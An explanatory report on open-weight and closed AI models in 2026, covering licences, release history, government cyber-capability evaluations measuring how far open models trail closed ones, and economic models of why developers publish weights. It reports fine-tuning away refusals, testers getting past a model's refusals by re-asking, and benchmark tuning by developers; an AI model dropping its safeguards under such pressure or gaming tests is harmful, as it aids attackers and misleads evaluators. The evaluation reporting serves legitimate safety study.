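# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: Competition, Security and the Risk of Conflict

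## What are open-weight and closed models, and who makes them?

AI developers distribute their models in two main ways. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers, or a partner's, and sell access over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Open-weight and closed developers compete for many of the same customers. The developer of a closed model can monitor, change or end its use at any time, but nobody can take back published weights that others have already copied.

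### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text and computer code. A large language model takes in text as a sequence of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

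Weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. They start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that prediction a little better. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The numbers a model learns, nearly all of them weights, are called parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned by predicting the next word in the text of 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

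After training, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with the file and the code to run it has the whole model without having paid to train it. But the weights have to fit in a computer's memory, so running the largest models requires buying or renting powerful hardware. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published in 2025, needs 16 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop has. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta published in October 2026, needs two top-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes each. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token (42 billion of the 816 billion, in this case), which reduces the computation per token but does not shrink the file.

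Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It takes far less computing power than the original training, according to an overview of open models by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that GPT-2, after fine-tuning on Amazon product reviews, could write new reviews to match a chosen star rating. Fine-tuning can also be used for harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and OpenAI reported that the resulting models could generate propaganda for them.

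Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the weights through training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects out of the training text, and later trained the models to refuse unsafe requests (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The company that runs a model can add other safeguards, such as logging requests, blocking some of them with a separate filter and closing the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove those.

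Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried removing the refusals itself. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data until it no longer refused, then measured what it could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even these versions did not reach the level that the company's safety policy labels "High" in either field. OpenAI was testing its own product and its own advisory group judged the outcome, although three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. The model stayed below "High" because it was not capable enough, so a stronger model could reach that level once its refusals were removed.

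### Open-weight, open-source and the degrees between

People often call any downloadable model "open-source", but the term has a fixed meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains that definition, published one for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be allowed to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight developer may publish only the parameters.

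The definition does not require developers to release all the training data, and this was the most contested point in drafting it. Critics argue that without the data nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the law often allows developers to train on data but not to share it (medical records are the clearest example), and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because components were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive. OSI does not treat these results as certifications.

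Few prominent models meet the standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the information about data that OSI asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had little reason to understate how open these releases are. One exception outside that group is Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in September 2025 with its weights, data and training code.

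Open-weight models also differ in how much their licences allow. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, two standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. Meta attached "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is free to use and modify under an acceptable use policy, but firms that sell access to AI models and belong to a group earning over $20 million a year need a separate agreement, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Either the acceptable use policy or the separate agreement requirement is enough to keep a model outside OSI's definition, whatever else the developer publishes.

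Closed models vary as well. Some are available only to the developer's staff. Others are available to the public through a website or an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's machines and under its rules. A closed model can later become open-weight. In July 2026, Alibaba had promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but had not yet done so, so the model was still closed.

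### What developers and users can do after release

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: monitor use | Yes, on its own service and by agreement with partners | Only on a service it runs itself | Same as open-weight |
| Developer: refuse a customer | Yes, by denying or closing an account | On its own service; elsewhere only through the licence | On its own service; the licence must allow everyone else |
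| Developer: repair a flaw | Yes, for all users at once | Can publish a new version; old copies keep the flaw | Same as open-weight |
| Developer: withdraw the model | Yes | Can take down its own download page, but not the copies | Same as open-weight |
| User: inspect | Outputs only, in most cases | The weights, but seldom the training code or data | Weights, code and a full description of the data |
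| User: modify | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one | Yes, within the licence | Yes, for any purpose, and can rebuild a similar model |
| User: run privately | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |

Developers find it hard to enforce a licence that excludes certain customers, because they cannot see what happens to downloaded copies. Chinese researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited such use. A licence has more force against a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which may be why the terms for Ergo focus on such companies.

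Inspection has limits too, because the file contains billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can run experiments on them that they cannot run on a closed model, but as OSI concedes, large language models develop their behaviour in ways that are often unpredictable and hard to explain, even for the people who trained them. The training code and data help with a different task, finding out where a fault came from.

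Many customers rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of downloading it. That company can monitor requests and close accounts, much as a closed developer would. Customers still depend less on one company than they would with a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights. If one host raises its price or drops the model, the customer can move to another or run a private copy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven API platforms that carried the model on its first day.

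### How release practice changed from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version of the model, saying that people could use the full one to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. In May it adopted a "staged release", under which it would publish successively larger versions over several months so that others could study the effects of each before the next came out. Meanwhile, it would share the larger versions with selected partners. OpenAI published the full weights in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and a survey by partners at Cornell University suggested that releasing the full model would change little. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3.

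Meta took the opposite course with its Llama models. It made the weights of the first two generations available in 2023. The French company Mistral AI published its first open-weight models the same year. In 2024 Meta released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that competed with closed models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The release drew wide attention to how many Chinese companies were publishing weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

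Meta changed direction twice in 2026. In April it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a version of the model it had kept closed in April. Between April and August, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

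### The developers in late 2026

The leading closed models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models (including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) and Google's Gemini. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also keeps most of its work closed. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) names five Chinese open-weight developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM). Mistral AI is the main European open-weight developer. American ones include Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models.

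Several companies make both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra and has given away gpt-oss. Google keeps Gemini closed but has published T5 and the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models. Meta published Muse Spark Open shortly after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI and Meta have both kept the stronger model closed and published a weaker one. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe a company's decision about a particular model, and it may decide differently about the next.

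A developer's nationality is at best a rough guide to whether its models are open or closed. CNN's explainer *Open vs. closed* (August 2026) puts the United States ahead in closed models and China ahead in open ones. Test results from Amazon, an American competitor, support the ranking for open models. When it launched Ergo, Amazon (2026) published a comparison of eight open-weight models on nine public tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best score on eight of them. Ergo led on the ninth and on three further tests that Amazon had devised.

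The pattern is recent, however. After the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, CSET still described the open ecosystem as based mainly in the United States and allied countries. American companies have since returned to releasing open-weight models, and they compete with one another as well as with China. Less than seven weeks after Meta claimed to have the most capable American open-weight model, Amazon published higher scores for Ergo on most of the same tests.

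A model can also run in a different country from the one where it was trained. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, offers three Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An American business that uses Kimi through Bedrock is using a Chinese model on Amazon's computers, and Amazon, not Moonshot AI, can cut off the service.

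## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to eight months earlier. Estimates vary because testers use different tasks, and a model can be close behind on some tasks and far behind on others. Much of the most detailed evidence concerns cyberattacks, where British and American government institutes have tested open-weight models.

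### How testers measure a lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did equally well on them, and count the months between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its lag on those tasks was therefore four months. On other tasks, the lag might be longer or shorter.

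Testers therefore like to combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, an office of the US Department of Commerce, does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets a number θ for its ability and each task gets a number δ for its difficulty. CAISI chooses the numbers that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, on the assumption that a model solves a task with probability

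p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales abilities so that a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of success on the same task.

A model rated 400 points below another has one tenth the odds of solving a given task. If the stronger model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the weaker model's are 1 to 10 and it succeeds about 9% of the time. If the stronger model solves an easier task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so the weaker model's are 0.9 to 1 and it succeeds about 47% of the time. The same 400-point gap can look large or small in percentages, depending on how hard the task is.

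The formula assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything by the same factor, but the gap between real models varies by task, and a single score averages over that variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a set of mathematics problems but lost by 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles.

### CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted fields: cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By the formula, if GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time. The closest match among earlier closed models was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

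DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. They showed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI has a stake in the comparison as part of the American government, but its precautions make its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. It committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had set the model up badly.

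CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was six months behind closed models overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. Its overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and it matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

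### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of the open-weight lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for the analysis because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

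The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

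For the second part, AISI used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps in sequence to reach the final goal, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model worked alone, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averaged the results over ten runs.

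GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this range, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyberattacks even when new.

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. CAISI's results from late 2025 fit the earlier estimate. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025, still trailed the older GPT-5 and Opus 4 on multi-step cyber and software tasks. But the evidence that the lag has narrowed since then rests on two open-weight models, and the result for one of them, V4 Pro, on the cyber range falls outside the 4 to 7 months.

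The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' hardware, so actual costs may differ.

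Safeguards barely impeded the tests. V4 Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose.

AISI lists several limits of its tests. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks. When a model stalls on a range, testers cannot tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests don't measure abilities outside cybersecurity.

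The main limit of AISI's figures is that the closed models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched all came out by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so defenders would benefit if open-weight models took longer to match these two.

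### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the best closed models.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each vulnerability, the model receives a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. It tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Testers check for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The score is the share of all possible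 achievements that the model reaches.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. These scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 could often make progress with a flaw, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. Small differences in this score should be treated with caution, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report earlier that month.

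On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so these averages don't show what share of the work each model completed.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. AISI had first reported a complete run by any model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, so an open-weight developer needed only about three months to produce a model that could finish the range, though not reliably. Even a 10% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure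 could be below 1% or above 40%. On a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

Both institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular later tested a copy of the model on its own machines and found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve looking for flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

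### Why the figures differ

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months on that index for the period since January 2026, half the lag CAISI found for V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model from August 2026, six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber tests.

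| Tester | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
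| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best at each date since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. The table lists three different lags for V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks suggested a fourth, of about two months. Lags tend to be longer on long tasks than on short ones, because an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

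Some benchmarks are now too easy to show differences between strong models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, they scored 42% and 80%. An index that includes many nearly solved benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than an index built from hard tasks.

Public benchmarks are also less reliable because their questions, and sometimes the answers, circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, and because developers can tune a model to the kind of task they know it will face. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. The larger gap on PortBench is consistent with the suspicion that open-weight developers tune for public tests, but does not prove it, since the two benchmarks involve different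 work and PortBench is harder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, suspects the same of that model (*Import AI 465*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as another possible reason for the model's uneven results.

Token limits affect the results because a model with more tokens can try more approaches. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. It reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when testers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. A tight limit can therefore hide much of what a model can do, and may hide more for some models than for others. To check for this, AISI raised the limit in its own study to 50 million tokens per task on a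 larger set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. An attacker could run V4 Pro on The Last Ones about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. None of the lags in the table account for this.

Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's ability. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5–10% lower. The software around a model, which lets it run programs and keep track of its work, can matter as much. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a security contest in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied with some set-ups that used closed models. A Claude Opus model solved 35 with software built by the company that ran the test. Scores for closed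 models also depend on whether the developer switches off its safeguards for the test. AISI and CAISI tested American models with the outer layer of safeguards off, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Finally, a lag in months does not show how much better the best closed model currently is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on another general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In Epoch AI's figures, the average lag since January 2026 was four months, but the average gap in score was 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI about eight months. If closed developers make a sudden jump, the gap in score widens at once, while the lag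 in months grows only as time passes without an open model matching it.

### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

No independent test up to early December 2026 has shown an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Anthropic, which considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, gave selected organisations access in April. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, came closer to Mythos Preview but did not fully exploit any of the flaws.

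The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview complicates the question. According to Epoch AI, some testers used an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports AISI's May results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Kimi K3's single complete run is well short of that.

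Some press reports overstated the evidence. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote in July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, citing a test by the security company Semgrep. That test covered one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Spotting a common flaw in source code is a much smaller task than building a working exploit or taking over a network.

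GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit flaws. In October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models. Counted back from August, that lag puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, may do better when independent testers try them on the same tasks.

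This method can measure a lag only at levels that open-weight models have already reached. In mid-October, six months after the release of Mythos Preview, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index still scored below it. The lag at that level will therefore be longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 on cyber benchmarks.

Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger defences, whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models from OpenAI took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

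According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the OpenAI models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so the lag of open-weight models on it can't be calculated yet.

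## Why would a developer give its weights away?

A developer that publishes its weights gives its product to both customers and rivals. It can still gain if outsiders improve the model, if it earns its money from something people use with the model, or if it is behind and has few paying customers to lose. But in 2025 and 2026, open-weight models earned much less than closed ones for the same amount of use.

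### A race against the best rival

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, describe the choice as a game between developers in a race. Each developer either opens its model or keeps it closed, and its position is a number that stands for its scientific progress:

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ, summed over all other developers j.

Here dᵢ is the position developer i reaches by its own work, and aᵢ is 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays closed. If it opens, it gains δᵢ, for example because outsiders repair and extend the model or because its reputation attracts researchers. Δᵢⱼ is what developer j gains when i opens, so Δⱼᵢ in the formula is what i gains when j opens. (The paper reverses the two letters in places.)

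A developer's payoff is its position minus that of its best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ.

It therefore opens if its own gain is at least as large as the amount its release adds to the best rival's position:

δᵢ ≥ max μⱼ (if i opens) − max μⱼ (if i stays closed).

With only two developers, this becomes δᵢ ≥ Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6, so their payoffs are 4 and −4. If the follower releases its weights, it gains 2 and the leader gains 1, which puts them at 8 and 11. The follower's payoff rises to −3, so it releases its weights. If the leader releases its weights, it gains 2 but the follower gains 3. The leader's payoff falls by 1 whatever the follower does, so it keeps its weights closed.

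The starting positions do not affect these decisions, so both developers would choose the same way if the follower stood at 9 instead of 6. The follower releases its weights because the leader gains little from them. Mladenovic and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption about weaker developers, but they do not measure these gains.

Positions start to matter when there are three developers. In this example, a third developer starts at 5, and releasing its weights would add 2 to its own position, 4 to the follower's and 1 to the leader's. If it alone opens, the leader ends up at 11, the follower at 10 and the third developer at 7. The third developer's payoff rises from −5 to −4, so it opens even though this helps the follower more than itself. The leader's advantage over its nearest rival shrinks from 4 to 1, so a weak developer can hurt the leader by helping another developer catch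 up.

The paper calls this a winner-takes-all race, but its payoff measures the size of the gap. If only first place mattered, the follower in the two-player example would gain nothing by moving from −4 to −3. The game better fits a market in which a smaller gap wins more customers.

The paper also states a condition under which the developers' choices maximise total progress, but by its own formula total progress is highest when everyone opens, as long as no release sets anyone back. In the two-player example, the positions add up to 16 if both stay closed, 19 if only the follower opens and 24 if both do. The total stays at 19 because the leader is better off staying closed.

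### Openness and keeping customers

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks at customers instead of progress. In its game, an established developer sells access to its model, and another company builds an application on it. The developer sets a fee and a level of openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the company adapts and uses it more, and the developer earns more in fees. In the second period, a newcomer offers an equally capable model for a low fee, and the company decides whether to switch.

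The company has learned how to work with the first model, which makes staying cheaper. But the information and tools that the developer published also make the newcomer's model easier to adopt. The company stays if

k Q₁ ≥ η₁,

where Q₁ is how much it adapted the model in the first period, k is how much that experience helps it later, and η₁ is the developer's first-period openness.

The developer chooses among three strategies. Under "Harvest" it opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. Under "Defend" it keeps the high fee but limits openness so that the customer stays. Under "Dominate" it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that it can be fairly open and still keep the customer. With the values behind one of the paper's figures, the formulas give these total profits:

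| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen (maximum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

As experience becomes more valuable, openness first falls and then rises. A developer may therefore be open either because it expects to lose its customers anyway or because it is confident it will keep them.

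A law that requires full openness can backfire in this game. At k = 0.25, the developer would choose Dominate without the law. Under the law it can no longer keep the company as a customer, so it switches to Harvest and raises its fee. The company's adaptation work falls from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, then rises from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain. The trap can disappear if the company's experience carries over to the newcomer's model.

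The game lets the developer charge a high fee even for a fully open model. In practice, other hosts can sell access to published weights for less, which would make Harvest less profitable. The game also barely covers the case where the developer's model is much better or worse than the newcomer's.

### Partial openness under regulation

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes differences in performance and adds a regulator. A developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist company then fine-tunes it. The regulator sets a threshold t above which a model counts as open, and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty can be the cost of complying with rules that don't apply to open models. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties.

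The developer keeps its model closed if the penalty is too small:

p < t × (α₀ + (s − r − c) α₁).

α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ its performance afterwards. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is s, the value of a good reputation from opening is r, and the cost of running the model for customers is c. α₀ also appears on its own because a stronger model costs more to prepare for release. Take s = 0.5, r = 0.15, c = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, and suppose that fine-tuning adds almost nothing. A model with performance 1 then stays closed unless the penalty exceeds 0.67. At performance 5, the penalty has to exceed 3.35.

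Without regulation, developers in this game tend to partly open weak models, because the specialist's improvements bring in revenue that the model could not earn alone. They close strong models, which sell without help. A well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, but when it is strong, the rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist. If the rule's penalty is too low for its threshold, the developer pays the penalty and stays closed, and nobody gains. If both are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

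Qiu and colleagues note that closed models have outperformed open-weight ones in each generation, as their game predicts. This supports the general idea that weaker developers open their models more, but it doesn't show why, since Mladenovic and colleagues predict the same pattern for a different reason.

All three papers leave out important parts of the real market. None counts the harm that strangers could do with a released model, although Qiu and colleagues include managing safety risks in the cost of release. None limits computing power, yet a developer with too few chips to serve its customers loses less by letting other companies host its model. The papers also assume that rivals learn nothing from a closed model, although they can do so through distillation. Finally, they assume that every developer pursues its own gain, but a government may want its country's models to spread for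 political reasons.

### The commercial motives of particular developers

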